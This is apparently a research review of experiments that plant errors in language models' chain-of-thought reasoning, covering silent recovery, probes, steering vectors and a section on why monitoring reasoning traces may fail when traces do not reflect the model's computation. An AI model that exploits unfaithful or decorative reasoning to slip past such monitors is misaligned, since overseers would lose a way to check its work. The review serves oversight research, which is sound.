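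Jia and Mu's accuracy figures are much lower than those reported elsewhere. The Llama model that scored 55.3% in their tests scored 86.2% on GSM8K in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025). The R1-distilled model scored 38.5%, against about 85% on public benchmarks. Jia and Mu tried three prompt formats with it, got 38% to 44% each time, and attribute the low scores to always taking the most likely token. Since they define difficulty by the model's own accuracy, part of what they call difficulty may come from their setup.

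### Silent or explicit depends on the labeller's instructions

Jia and Mu labelled the continuations by searching for words such as "wait" and "actually", then had Claude Haiku judge the cases this search could not settle. They wrote four versions of the judge's instructions and applied each to all 15,336 continuations with right answers. The share labelled as silent recovery ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across the versions. Propagation stayed the same only because they did not relabel the continuations with wrong answers.

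Much of the disagreement concerns cases like this one from the logical expressions. The planted step gave the value of "not(True)" as True, and the model went on to use the correct value, False, without comment. Under the instructions used for the main results, this counts as an explicit repair because the model corrected the value by computing with the right one. A stricter reading would not count it as explicit, since the model never showed that it had noticed the error.

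Two people then labelled 500 continuations without seeing the automatic labels, and agreed on 97.4% of them. Their joint labels matched the published labels on only 76.0%. Of 119 continuations with the published label "explicit repair", they judged 86 to be silent recoveries. Their labels agreed best with the version of the instructions that had produced the 89.2% figure. The first table's figures for explicit repairs are therefore probably too high, and those for silent recoveries too low.

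The human check also found mistakes in the propagation label. Of 35 BIG-Bench Hard continuations labelled as propagation, 14 had reached the right answer. Most of these were mislabelled because the answer-extraction program picked up a stray letter "A". In a random sample of 60 continuations, the annotators found propagation in 6 of 25 from BIG-Bench Hard, 4 of 27 from MMLU and none of 8 from GSM8K. The order of the three sets is the same, but the gap between BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU is much smaller, and the sample is too small to measure it. The extraction fault should not affect the multistep arithmetic results, which do not depend on answers in words or letters.

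### Predicting the outcome from activations

Jia and Mu also trained probes on Gemma's activations around the planted step to predict what the model would do. The best probe for propagation, a small neural network, was right in 86% of cases. A linear probe for silent recovery was right in 79% of cases, 12 points better than always guessing the more common outcome.

An earlier version of the probe separated all three outcomes with 99.9% accuracy. However, the keyword rule behind its labels had marked some types of planted error as explicit repairs because the planted text contained words like "actually", so the probe could predict those labels just by recognising the type of error. After relabelling, accuracy fell to 75%. Against human labels, the probe for silent recovery scored 67%, compared with 61% for labelling everything as silent. The activations carry some information about the outcome,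 but less than the first figures suggested.

They then tried to change the outcome by steering, adding the direction that the probe associated with propagation to the activations at varying strengths in 11,556 generations. This direction had no more effect than a random one. Combining eight directions at the strongest setting changed the outcome in 14 of 57 propagating cases and had almost no effect on silent recoveries.

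### What this means for monitoring

Jia and Mu are pessimistic about supervising a model by reading its reasoning. On easy problems, the model reaches its answer regardless of the text, so a monitor may flag a harmless error or approve a clean trace that didn't affect the answer. On hard problems, the text does affect the answer, but the model follows a wrong step to the end, so a monitor would have to intervene before the model finishes. This leaves the least time to act on the problems where errors are most likely to spread.

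The argument about hard problems applies only if the monitor works while the model is writing. A monitor that reads the finished trace before anyone uses the answer has enough time, and high propagation helps it because the error that caused the wrong answer is in the text.

The argument about easy problems is stronger, but Jia and Mu acknowledge a limit. If a model ignores a planted 38 in the bakery problem, it doesn't need that sentence. However, the experiment can't show whether the sentences the model wrote itself accurately describe its computation.

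All three models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, and each trace contained one planted error. How hard a task is depends on the model, so these results don't show which tasks would be hard enough to make a much larger model depend on its written steps.

### Wrong sums, changed units and model size

Aravindan and Kejriwal tested a much wider range of models, from Ministral 3B to GPT-5.2, but only on GSM8K. They corrupted the partial solutions in five ways. Averaged over the 13 models, a wrong sum lowered accuracy by 18.0 points, a change of units by 8.6, a false claim attributed to the problem's author by 2.8, skipped steps by 2.2 and irrelevant extra steps by 0.4. The false claim appeared next to the correct equation, so the model could compare the two. Skipped steps and irrelevant extra steps need not contain any error.

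The table shows accuracy before and after the two most harmful corruptions.

| Model | Wrong sum | Changed unit |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% → 22% | 83% → 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% → 61% | 87% → 80% |
| Ministral 8B | 98% → 69% | 95% → 89% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98% → 73% | 97% → 77% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 98% → 92% | 96% → 90% |
| Mistral Large | 97% → 89% | 97% → 96% |
| Qwen3 235B | 99% → 96% | 100% → 93% |
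| GPT-5.2 | 99% → 92% | 99% → 91% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% → 95% | 98% → 95% |

In one problem, a boy has 42 + 14 = 56 buttons and gives half of them away. Aravindan and Kejriwal changed the 56 to 54, and GPT-4o-mini halved 54 and answered 27. In another, they changed the result of 40 − 7 from 33 to 89. Mistral Large wrote that it would review the partial solution for mistakes, then recalculated 33 and answered correctly. This recovery is hard to classify as silent or explicit, because the model wrote that it was checking for mistakes but never mentioned the 89. The 89 is also absurd, which makes it easier to notice than a small change like 56 to 54.

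Larger models were much better at handling wrong sums. Aravindan and Kejriwal fitted a line to the ratio of corrupted to clean accuracy and found that it rose by 0.194 for each tenfold increase in parameters, compared with only 0.065 for changed units. The companies behind GPT, Claude and Gemini do not publish model sizes, so the sizes used for those models are guesses of 500 billion, 1.2 trillion or 2 trillion parameters. The larger models may also have had better training, which the study can't separate from size. GSM8K is easy for the larger models, so this result may be another form of the one that Jia and Mu found by varying the problems.

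Even GPT-5.2 lost 7 points when the injected error was a wrong sum and 8 when it was a changed unit. On 100 problems, these losses are barely larger than chance would produce, so they show that injected errors can make even the strongest models fail, but they are a poor estimate of how often.

Changed units are often not errors, so their results should be interpreted separately. In one example, David takes 160 minutes to wash some windows, and the altered solution gives the same duration as 9,600 seconds. The question asks for minutes, but GPT-4o-mini answered 9,600. Aravindan and Kejriwal warn that many other questions, such as "How long will it take?", don't specify a unit, so a correct answer in seconds could be marked wrong. This may be why the losses from changed units shrink less with model size. In another problem, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected the true statement that 3 hours are 10,800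 seconds, then solved the problem in minutes.

A planted statement can also cause a wrong answer even if the model does not adopt it. In a problem about someone who does 5 more squats each day, the planted statement was that the problem's author thinks 40 + 5 = 4. Ministral 8B did not use the 4, but it reinterpreted the question to mean that the daily increase itself grows by 5, and answered 60 instead of the correct 45.

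### Is an early or a late error worse?

Zhang and colleagues injected numerical and symbolic errors at different steps of correct solutions and had the model resume from the error. Errors in later steps were more likely to lead to a wrong final answer. Researchers have often assumed the opposite, because every later step can build on an early error. Zhang's team suggest that an early error often prompts the model to correct itself, whereas near the end the model is committed to its reasoning and no longer checks it.

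Von Recum and colleagues found that earlier interventions did more damage, and Jia and Mu found a similar pattern. In their study, 33.5% of errors spread when injected a quarter of the way through a solution, compared with 27.4% at the middle and 22.5% at three quarters. Part of this decline depends on how much the model still had to write. Errors spread 19.7% of the time with one or two steps remaining and 41.0% with nine or more. Among solutions with three or four steps left, late errors spread about as often as early ones (30.6% and 29.4%), which Jia and Mu attribute mainly to short solutions from BIG-Bench Hard.

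The designs differ most in what comes after the latest error.

| Study | Solutions | Latest error | What the model still has to write | More harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Short, by conventional models | Final calculations | Little beyond the answer | Late errors |
| Jia and Mu | Three steps or more, mostly by conventional models | Three quarters through | Usually one or more steps | Early errors |
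| Von Recum and colleagues | Long traces by reasoning models | Nine tenths through | The rest of the thinking, then the answer | Early errors |

In a short solution, the last step usually states the answer. If the bakery trace ends with "36 − 9 = 29 remain", the model only has to repeat 29. If the error comes in the first step, the model still has to subtract, and it may go back to the 3 trays and 12 rolls in the question. When the error is planted nine tenths of the way through a long trace, the model has often already written the right answer, and it can keep thinking after the error.

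A comparison in *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) supports this explanation. When a wrong answer appeared as the final step of the reasoning, the model gave that answer in 59% of cases. When the same wrong answer appeared in a header before the question, above the same reasoning, the model gave it in 2%. The model followed the wrong final step in 69% of its own chains and 63% of those written in advance, a difference within chance. The example from Cui and colleagues, in which DeepSeek-R1 worked through the multiplication correctly but then gave a tampered total, fits the same pattern.

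If copying a stated answer is the whole explanation, harm should jump at the last step and not rise steadily before it. Zhang and colleagues instead modelled the harm of an error at step $k$ of $K$ as a smooth exponential curve,

$$I(k) = w_a \, e^{\alpha k / K}$$

where they fitted $w_a$ and $\alpha$ to their injection results. They multiplied it by an estimate of how likely the step is to be faulty, and their correction method rechecks the steps with the highest products. Without shortening the reasoning, the method raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by only 0.7 points on GSM8K and 0.2 points on MATH-500, so its performance is little evidence that late steps are the ones to check.

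Models' own mistakes in long reasoning may often start early. In *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*, Chenkang, Yu and colleagues analysed failures on a selected set of mathematics problems. In 89% of these failures, the model committed to something wrong early on and never revised it, despite later reflection, new attempts and checks. Because they counted failures, the figure doesn't show how often models recover from an early mistake. It suggests that an early error can survive a lot of checking, which weakens the idea that early errors are safe because the model has time to correct them.

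### When the original figures are gone

In nearly all of these experiments, the model still has access to the question. Yee and colleagues found that GPT-4 recovered from copying errors more often than from calculation errors, presumably because it could look up the right number in the question. Long conversations and tasks often exceed the amount of text a model can process at once, so many systems replace older text with a summary. The summary can keep a wrong result but omit the figures it came from.

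*Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) differs from the other experiments in testing whether a model can recover after someone else points out the error. It uses 32 shopping problems and 32 logic puzzles. In one shopping problem, 7 notebooks cost $4 each and 9 pens cost $2 each, so the total is $46. The opening message claimed that the pens come to $27, which led the model to a total of $55. Up to eight further turns reused the wrong figure. Kwon then told the model that the pens subtotal was wrong, without giving the right one, and measured how often it arrived at $46.

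With the whole conversation in view, Llama 3.1 8B recovered in 79% of trials when corrected after one turn and in 50% when corrected after eight. A vaguer message, that something above was wrong, worked in 42% of trials after one turn and 4% after eight. Adding unrelated text between the error and the correction raised recovery, so the model was not forgetting the figures. It seems to have stuck to a conclusion it had repeated.

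Kwon next started a new conversation that contained only a short note from the old one. One version of the note kept the wrong total but not the item list, and the other kept the list but not the total. When pointed to the error, Llama and Grok 4.3 recovered from the first note in 0% of the arithmetic trials and from the second in 99% to 100%. Padding the first note with filler until it was at least as long as the second did not help.

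The 0% recovery rate follows from the design, as Kwon acknowledges, because no model can add up prices it can't see. On the logic puzzles, the models sometimes recovered, since the note kept a corrupted clue and there were few possible answers. The models' behavior when they could not recover is more informative. Given an empty note, Llama and Grok always declined to answer. Given the note with the wrong total, Llama gave a wrong answer in 17% of trials and Grok in 57%, and Grok's wrong answers always repeated the total from the note.

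GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 declined in both conditions. When Kwon required them to fill in a number, as many software tools do, they entered the inherited wrong total in 72% to 100% of trials. When the field was required but the note was empty, none of them entered that number. Some of the apparent caution of the strongest models therefore depends on whether the answer format lets them decline.

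A summary solves the problem only if it includes the original figures. Kwon wrote the successful notes from a template. When a weaker model wrote the notes instead, following a one-line instruction to keep the figures and drop the conclusion, recovery was between 49% and 88%. It reached 100% when a stronger model wrote them. Sonnet and Opus always recovered even when the note included the wrong total alongside the figures, and Llama did so in 95% of trials.

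## When the answer comes out right, did the model notice the error?

Kwon's models recovered reliably only when they still had the original figures, but this doesn't show what a model does with those figures. There are three main explanations for a silent recovery.

The model may have ignored the trace and solved the problem again from the question. It may have memorized the answer, because GSM8K and similar problem sets are public and probably appear in training data. Or it may have registered the error in its internal activations without mentioning it. In the bakery problem, any of the three would explain a final answer of 27 after a planted 38, but they predict different results when the experimenter changes the conditions.

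| Explanation | On a new problem | Without the question | Inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the problem again | Recovery continues | Recovery continues only if the trace contains the figures | No sign of the error is necessary |
| Remembered the answer | Recovery stops | Recovery continues if the trace identifies the problem | No sign of the error is necessary |
| Registered the error | Recovery continues | Recovery continues if the model can work out the right value | Activations differ after an error, and changing them changes how often the model recovers |

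Noticing the error and re-solving the problem can overlap. A model that detects that 38 is wrong still has to find 36, usually by multiplying again. The two differ in what prompts the new calculation. A model that repeats every calculation by default would recover from errors it never detected, and it would also repeat the calculations after a correct trace.

### Wrong thinking, right answer

Phan and colleagues planted short arithmetic errors at the start of the thinking phase in Qwen3-4B and the three R1-distilled models. The planted text was a few natural-sounding steps that stopped right after the error. A small model then checked both the conclusion of the thinking and the final answer against the correct answer.

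In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The planted text contained the error 3 + 4 = 6. The 32-billion-parameter model subtracted 6 from 16 and ended its thinking with earnings of $20. In its answer, it wrote 3 + 4 = 7, found that 9 eggs remained, and gave the correct $18. It never mentioned that its thinking had ended with a different figure.

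The R1 models reached the right answer after wrong thinking in more than half of the GSM8K problems and in 41% to 58% of the MATH-500 problems. They corrected the error during their thinking in fewer than 6% of the GSM8K problems. Qwen3-4B corrected its thinking more often, in 42.7% of the GSM8K problems and 81.9% of the MATH-500 problems. It reached the right answer after wrong thinking in only 20.1% of the GSM8K problems. For MATH-500, the paper gives this figure as 10.8% in one place and 5.8% in another.

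Phan's team call this pattern hidden self-correction. The correction doesn't appear in the thinking phase, but the answer shows the correct sum. Yee's annotators counted a recovery as faithful if the response redid the calculation, so they would probably have counted the $18 answer to Janet's problem as a faithful recovery.

### Testing memory and re-solving

To test whether the models remembered the answers, Phan's team had GPT-5 rewrite the GSM8K problems with new numbers, names and settings. For example, a problem about Janet's ducks became one about Carlos's orange orchard, with a different answer. The team also varied the original experiment in four ways. The table shows how often wrong thinking led to a right answer on GSM8K.

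| Condition | Qwen3-4B | R1, 8B | R1, 14B | R1, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 20% | 55% | 77% | 74% |
| Rewritten problems | 49% | 69% | 71% | 72% |
| Question removed | 12% | 41% | 62% | 67% |
| Answer starts with "Based on my thinking above" | 12% | 32% | 55% | 63% |
| Thinking ends right after the error | 81% | 67% | 78% | 80% |
| "Wait" added after the error | 3% | 22% | 31% | 30% |

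The rewritten problems are good evidence that the models were not recalling memorised answers. GPT-5 had only just written the problems, yet the rates stayed about the same for the two larger R1 models and rose for the other two. The problems keep the original solution steps, so a model may know the method from training, but applying a known method to new numbers still counts as solving the problem. The team did not run this test on MATH-500.

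Phan's team also conclude that the models did not simply ignore the trace and solve the problem again, because recovery continued when the question was missing. This argument is weaker. Without the question, the model must have taken its figures from the trace, so it cannot have ignored the trace altogether. But the trace still included the 3 eggs, the 4 eggs, the 16 and the $2 price, so a model could add 3 and 4 again and get 7 without noticing that the 6 was wrong. To rule this out, the team would have had to remove the figures and leave only the wrong result. Kwon did this in conversation notes, and recovery in arithmetic fell to zero.

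Starting the answer with "Based on my thinking above" was meant to make the models rely on their thinking. It reduced recovery by 8 to 23 percentage points on GSM8K, and on MATH-500 it cut the 32-billion-parameter model's recovery rate from 54% to 32%. These drops suggest that many of the original recoveries depended on the model being free to depart from its thinking. In the published example, though, the model wrote that phrase, then worked through the problem about Janet's eggs from the beginning and got $18.

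The R1 models still recovered in 67% to 80% of cases when their thinking ended right after the wrong sum and they went straight to writing the answer, which also fits re-solving. Qwen3-4B answered correctly about 63% of the time in the original experiment, counting answers it corrected while thinking, and 81% of the time when its thinking ended at the error, so continuing to think after the error did it more harm than good.

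The models' answers after correct thinking are further evidence. When the 32-billion-parameter model solved Janet's problem with no planted error, its answer also listed the eggs, added 3 and 4 to get 7, and calculated the earnings from there. The wording is almost the same as in its answer after the planted error. So at least in this example, the model recalculates everything in its answer whether or not there is an error to detect. Phan's team did not measure how often the models do this after correct thinking. Measuring that would have tested re-solving more directly than hiding the question did.

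### The critique vector

Phan's main evidence that the models register the error comes from their internal activations. The team collected pairs of runs on 1,000 GSM8K training problems. In one run of each pair, the thinking and the answer were both right. In the other, the thinking was wrong because of a planted error but the answer was right. For each run, they averaged the activations over all the tokens of the answer, then took the average difference between the runs:

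$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \left( h^{(\ell)}_{\text{error}}(q) - h^{(\ell)}_{\text{clean}}(q) \right)$$

Here $Q$ is the set of questions, $\ell$ is a layer of the model, and $h$ is the average activation in that layer. They call $v_\ell$ the critique vector. To steer a model, they add a multiple of the vector to its activations at one layer:

$$h_{\text{steered}} = h + \alpha v_\ell$$

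A positive $\alpha$ should make the model more critical, and a negative $\alpha$ less so. The team also used the logit lens to convert the vector into a score for each word in the model's vocabulary. The highest-scoring words included "wrongly" and "Nope" for Qwen3-4B and "Wait" and "however" for the 32-billion-parameter R1 model.

With errors planted in its reasoning on GSM8K, Qwen3-4B reached the right answer in 77% of cases without steering, nearly 90% with positive steering, and slightly more than 50% with negative steering. Positive steering also improved results on ProcessBench, a collection of math solutions in which people have marked the first mistake. It raised the rate at which the models located errors by about 5% and their overall accuracy by about 2 points. Steering with the model's own representation of the word "wrong" had no consistent effect.

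The benefits were much smaller on ordinary problems without planted errors. On MATH-500, positive steering changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +1.4 points. The team also report gains on GSM8K, but their baseline for Qwen3-4B was 57.7%. In their other runs without planted errors, the same model answered 96% of GSM8K problems correctly. The two set-ups must differ in some way, so these gains are hard to interpret.

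### Does the vector represent noticing?

The critique vector could capture any difference between answers that follow wrong thinking and answers that follow right thinking, so the team trained linear probes to tell the two groups apart. The probes reached an AUROC between 0.996 and 1.000. AUROC is the chance that a random example from one group scores higher than a random example from the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

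To check whether the probe was only detecting the corrupted text, Phan's team applied it to runs in which both the thinking and the answer were wrong. It classed 64% to 68% of these failures as recoveries, compared with about 99% of the real recoveries. The team regards 64% to 68% as close to the 50% that guessing would give, and concludes that the probe detects recovery. But a probe that detected only recovery should have classed almost none of the failures as recoveries, so the result suggests that the probe also responds to the wrong thinking itself.

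A second probe, trained only on runs with wrong thinking, separated recoveries from failures with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99 on GSM8K. This is better evidence that the two differ, but it doesn't show when the difference arises, because the team averaged the activations over the whole answer. In a recovery, the answer includes a 7 where the thinking had a 6, whereas in a failure, it probably repeats the 6. The probe may be detecting this contradiction after the model has already written the right sum. To show that the model notices the error before it answers, the probe would have to predict recovery from activations recorded before the answer begins.

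Steering gives better evidence of a cause because it changes behaviour, but it could work by making the model more doubtful in general. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, Theron (2026) found that doubt makes models correct more errors even if they have not noticed any. Four open models solved mathematics problems and wrote a confidence percentage after each step. Theron used Claude Opus 5.5 to find the first mistake in 2,017 faulty traces. At that step, each model's average confidence that it was on track was between 95.1% and 99.9%. Confidence fell by 10 points or more in only 8.7% of Llama-3.1-8B's faulty traces and in at most 1.6% of the other models'.

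Theron then replaced the percentages at the mistake with either 10% or 95% and had the model continue. The low figure raised the correction rate by 3.7 to 22.5 points, depending on the model. Inserting the same low figure after a correct step reduced the share of problems solved by up to 22.8 points, because the models abandoned sound reasoning. So these models could often repair an error if something made them doubt the step, but they did not express doubt at the right place themselves. Positive steering with the critique vector similarly made Qwen3-4B reject correct solutions in a few cases. We would expect this if the vector adds doubt, and a model that doubts everything can recover from an error without identifying it.

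Jia and Mu steered along the directions their own probes had found, but this mostly failed to change what a model did with an error. Their main model had no reasoning training, and they tried to change the type of outcome, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

### What happened without planted errors

Phan's team also ran the four models on the same problem sets without injecting errors. The thinking and the answer almost always agreed. On GSM8K, the 8-billion-parameter R1 model reached a right answer after wrong thinking in 1.9% of all its runs, and each of the other three models did so in 0.5% or less. The team infers that models use their critique ability only when there is an injected error.

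However, these percentages are shares of all runs, and in the great majority the thinking was right, so there was no error to recover from. The relevant figure is the share of right answers among runs with wrong thinking.

| Model | Wrong thinking on GSM8K | Wrong thinking, right answer | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4.1% | 0.2% | about 5% |
| R1, 8B | 17.5% | 1.9% | about 11% |
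| R1, 14B | 7.3% | 0.5% | about 7% |
| R1, 32B | 5.5% | 0.5% | about 9% |

The R1 model with 8 billion parameters recovered from about 11% of its own wrong conclusions. After planted errors, it recovered 55% to 59% of the time. On MATH-500, the four models together reached about 70 wrong conclusions and recovered from three.

A large gap remains, but part of it comes from how the team counted. If a model made a mistake but noticed and corrected it before the end of its thinking, the run counted as one with correct thinking because the conclusion was right. The figures therefore leave out mistakes that models repaired while thinking, so they aren't evidence that models rarely correct themselves. The problems also differ in difficulty. When a model reaches a wrong conclusion without interference, the problem is usually hard for it, and working through it again in the answer is likely to fail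 for the same reason. A planted error can make the thinking wrong even on an easy problem, where the model can correct it by redoing the sum.

### A probe that predicts wrong answers

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for an internal signal of models' own mistakes, with no planted errors. They tested nine models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, eight of them conventional and one R1-distilled. Each solved MATH-500 problems step by step. The team recorded the activations at the last token of each finished trace and trained a linear probe to predict whether the answer was wrong:

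$$p(\text{wrong}) = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

The probe multiplies the activations $h$ by learned weights $w$, adds a constant $b$, and uses the function $\sigma$ to turn the result into a probability. Qwen2.5-3B's probe, trained on 100 problems, reached an AUROC of 0.95 on 200 others. When the researchers trained and tested within the 100 problems, AUROCs ranged from 0.67 to 0.98 across the nine models. Qwen2.5-3B's stated confidence averaged 4.87 out of 5 for correct traces and 4.55 for wrong ones, and had an AUROC of only 0.67.

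Yuan and colleagues conclude that models detect their errors internally but express confidence in them. They also argue that the signal appears before any error does, because a probe on the first step alone had an AUROC of 0.79, while a classifier that used only the words of that step had 0.59. The 0.79 comes from a smaller set of 89 traces, on which the probe on the full trace reached only 0.80, so we shouldn't compare it with the 0.95. The text classifier also weighs only individual words, and a better classifier might have found more in the same text.

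A probe could also predict failure early without detecting any error, because a model may represent a problem as hard from the start and hard problems produce more wrong answers. To test this, the researchers generated five traces for each of 50 problems and compared right and wrong traces for the same problem. In three of the four conventional models, the wrong traces scored clearly higher on average, so the probe picks up something about the individual trace. The difference was small in Qwen2.5-14B, and it was reversed but not statistically significant in the R1-distilled model. Each comparison used 13 to 24 problems.

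The accuracy figures are another reason to doubt the probe's result for Qwen2.5-72B. Yuan's team report that the model solved 33% of the problems, while the 3-billion-parameter model in the same family solved 53%. In the study by Silver and colleagues, the 72-billion-parameter model solved 85% of MATH-500. The most likely reason for the low figure is that Yuan's team limited traces to 512 tokens, which may have cut off many of the longer solutions. If so, the probe's 0.98 for this model may partly reflect whether a trace was complete.

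The researchers then tried to use the signal to improve the models' answers, and nearly every attempt failed. Subtracting the error direction from the activations raised accuracy by at most 4 points and lowered it by 6 in one setting. Asking the models to revise their solutions lowered accuracy by 3 points, and requesting revisions only for wrong solutions raised it by just 1 point. Replacing activations from a wrong trace with some from a correct trace cut Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 65% to 35%, and a half-and-half blend cut it to zero. Subtracting the error direction did raise the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 33% to 47% in one test, but that test used only the very few problems that had both right and wrong traces.

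Yuan and colleagues compare the signal to a thermometer, which can measure a fever but can't cure it. The comparison fits most of their attempts, but not the one in which they used the probe only to choose between finished solutions. For that, the signal only has to tell a good solution from a bad one for the same problem, without influencing the model's reasoning. They generated 12 solutions per problem and picked the one the probe rated least likely to be wrong. Qwen2.5-3B got 62% of problems right this way, compared with 75% when they took the most common answer. At least one solution was right for 88% of problems. The poor result suggests that much of the 0.95 comes from telling hard problems from easy ones.

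The probe's examples of error awareness are traces that ended in wrong answers, so if the models do register some of their own errors, they don't always act on them. Even a reliable internal signal would therefore explain a silent recovery only if it made the model recalculate. Phan's steering experiments come closer than Yuan's to showing that a signal has this effect, but both teams gained little from steering on problems without planted errors.

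### Did the answer depend on the wrong step?

A model can also reach the right answer because it barely used the corrupted step. Lanham and colleagues took unchanged answers as a sign that a model had not used its reasoning. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) points out that this inference can be wrong when a trace contains the same result twice. Suppose the bakery trace calculates 3 × 12 = 36 and then checks that 12 + 12 + 12 = 36. Changing either line may leave the answer at 27, because the other line still supplies the 36, even though the model uses both.

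To allow for this, they test each step $s$ twice, once with the earlier steps $C$ intact and once with those steps corrupted ($C'$). They change the numbers in the step slightly, producing $s'$, and measure how far the model's confidence $p$ in its answer moves. The score is the average of the two changes:

$$\text{score}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big( \big|p(C, s) - p(C, s')\big| + \big|p(C', s) - p(C', s')\big| \Big)$$

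Most steps scored close to zero. A Qwen2.5 model's steps averaged about 0.03 on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, and only 6.4% scored above 0.3. Newer models had similar results, with about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's steps scoring below 0.005. Some steps that appeared to check earlier work also had almost no effect on the answer, including about 12% of the Qwen model's.

Zhao and colleagues could also make a model use or disregard a particular step. They took cases in which the model answered correctly despite an error in a step, and steered its activations along a direction that separates high-scoring steps from low-scoring ones. In some of these cases, the model then followed the error and answered wrongly. Steering in the opposite direction made models disregard errors that they had followed. This suggests that a model can also recover silently by giving a wrong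 step little weight, without detecting the error or starting again from the question. Steering towards a step also increased the model's attention to it, which fits this explanation.

These experiments all used open models because researchers need access to the activations. But in *Decorative Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Saffarini tested eleven commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5, by examining only their answers. He planted four kinds of error in each model's reasoning on 30 problems: a wrong sum, reversed logic, a changed fact and a deleted step. He asked each model for the answer that followed from the corrupted reasoning and, separately, the answer it reached from scratch.

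In about a fifth of the trials, the model's answer didn't change after the error, although the model could repeat the corrupted reasoning when asked. Saffarini calls this reasoning decorative. He classifies the reasoning as faithful in 56.1% of trials, and roughly a quarter of trials fit neither description. The newest models scored 67% to 69% on this measure of faithfulness, and the smallest scored 35% to 42%. That seems to be the opposite of what Lanham and colleagues reported about larger models, but the task requires a model to keep its answers to two parts separate. More capable models are probably better at following such instructions, whatever role their reasoning plays.

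Saffarini also asked the models whether a corrupted trace contained an error. They said it did in 4.1% of trials when he gave them a hint and 1.5% when he didn't. These rates probably depend on how he put the question as well as on what the models can recognise, so they are weak evidence that frontier models recover without noticing the error. When the steps in the traces were labelled "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, the apparent detection rate rose above 95%, which Saffarini attributes to the models matching pieces of text. OpenAI's o3 also located most of the mistakes in von Recum's tests, so GPT-5 can very likely detect more than a few percent of the errors in a trace.

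## Do models treat injected errors as they treat their own?

Most of the recovery rates so far come from mistakes that an experimenter or another model wrote. Applying them to a model's own mistakes assumes that the model responds to both in the same way. The main objection to the method is that there are good reasons to doubt this assumption.

### Why an inserted mistake may be easier to reject

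A model that can solve the bakery problem would hardly ever write "3 × 12 = 38" itself. When an experimenter changes the 36 to 38, the question still gives 3 trays of 12 rolls and the model can still multiply them, so it has good reason to reject the 38.

Suppose instead that a model misreads the question, takes it to mean 12 rolls spread over 3 trays, and calculates 12 − 9 = 3. Checking the subtraction will not help, because the mistake follows from what the model already takes to be true. Rereading the question may not help either, because the model may misread it again. A model could therefore reject nearly every injected error and still keep most of its own, and its recovery rate would then be a poor measure of its reliability.

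The objection is about which mistakes end up in the trace. An experimenter can plant any mistake anywhere, whereas a model mostly makes mistakes that are plausible by its own computation, on problems that are hard for it. The objection does not depend on who typed the error, because a model has no record of that.

### Editing a sum changes how the model processes it

In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues at Brown University (2026) argue that editing a chain of thought to measure its effect changes that effect. They studied how GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, adds two three-digit numbers. The model usually splits the second number and adds the parts in turn. For 111 + 435, it writes "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546". The researchers produced 256 traces in this format, each with different numbers.

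They first changed a number in one step and looked only at the next number the model wrote. For example, if the second 511 is changed to 611, a model that uses the altered number should add 30 to it and write 641. The model followed the altered number in 39.3% of cases, averaged over five steps. Even when it only had to copy the total it had just reached, it copied the altered total about half the time and otherwise gave the original one.

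The researchers then let the model continue freely after each edit, which produced 3,072 continuations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled all of them, and two people also labelled 60.

| What the model did | Human labels | Automatic labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed out the error and corrected it | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Followed the error to a wrong answer | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Added an extra step that cancelled the error | 10.0% | 15.7% |
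| Kept the error in its sums but gave the right total | 13.3% | 6.0% |

The human sample covers only five addition problems, with 12 edits each, so the automatic labels may better show how common each response is. In an example of the third kind, an edit made the model start 252 + 175 by adding 500, and it then subtracted 325 to reach the correct 427. The researchers interpret this as the model justifying an answer it had already worked out. But the model could also have found the 325 by subtracting 175 from 500, without knowing the answer.

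A language model processes each token through a series of layers. To find out how the model resists an edit, the researchers left the text unchanged and replaced the activations at a single layer with those that the altered number would have produced. The model mostly followed the altered number when they did this at layers 5 to 19, and mostly gave the original result when they did it at earlier or later layers. They suggest that the early layers check a number against the rest of the text, so an alteration made after this check goes undetected.

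A second experiment tested the role of attention, the mechanism that sets how much the model draws on each earlier token. The researchers recorded attention patterns from 20 other, unedited additions and forced the model to use them while it processed the edited traces. The model followed the altered 611 in 73.3% of cases, compared with 21.1% when its attention was free to change. With patterns recorded from edited versions of the 20 additions, the rate was 14.7%, so imposing a pattern from another addition does not by itself make the model follow the error. The researchers conclude that an edit makes the model stop relying on a step it would otherwise have used.

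The result is clearest for this step. A few others showed a similar but mostly weaker effect, and at the step that copies the final total, imposing the unedited patterns made the model follow the alteration less often. The team also subtracted a direction associated with backtracking from the model's activations, and the model then followed the alteration 56.6% of the time, up from 21.1%. But activations after an edit did not differ from normal ones along that direction, so the researchers call this result inconclusive.

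A less prominent finding may matter more for the objection. The trace contains 511 twice, first as the result of one sum and then as the start of the next. The model's next number followed an edit to the first 511 in 9.4% of cases, to the second in 21.1%, and to both in 100%. Altering only one of the last two statements of the total never changed the final answer, but altering both changed it in 99.2% of cases.

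So the model resisted a planted number only when it disagreed with the one beside it. A model that miscalculates normally carries its wrong result into the next step, so the text stays consistent, as it did when the researchers edited both numbers. This fits Yee's finding that GPT-4 recovered much less often from calculation errors that appeared twice. An experiment that cuts the trace right after a single wrong number may therefore overstate how well models recover from errors they have already built on.

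### Sentences that the model might have written itself

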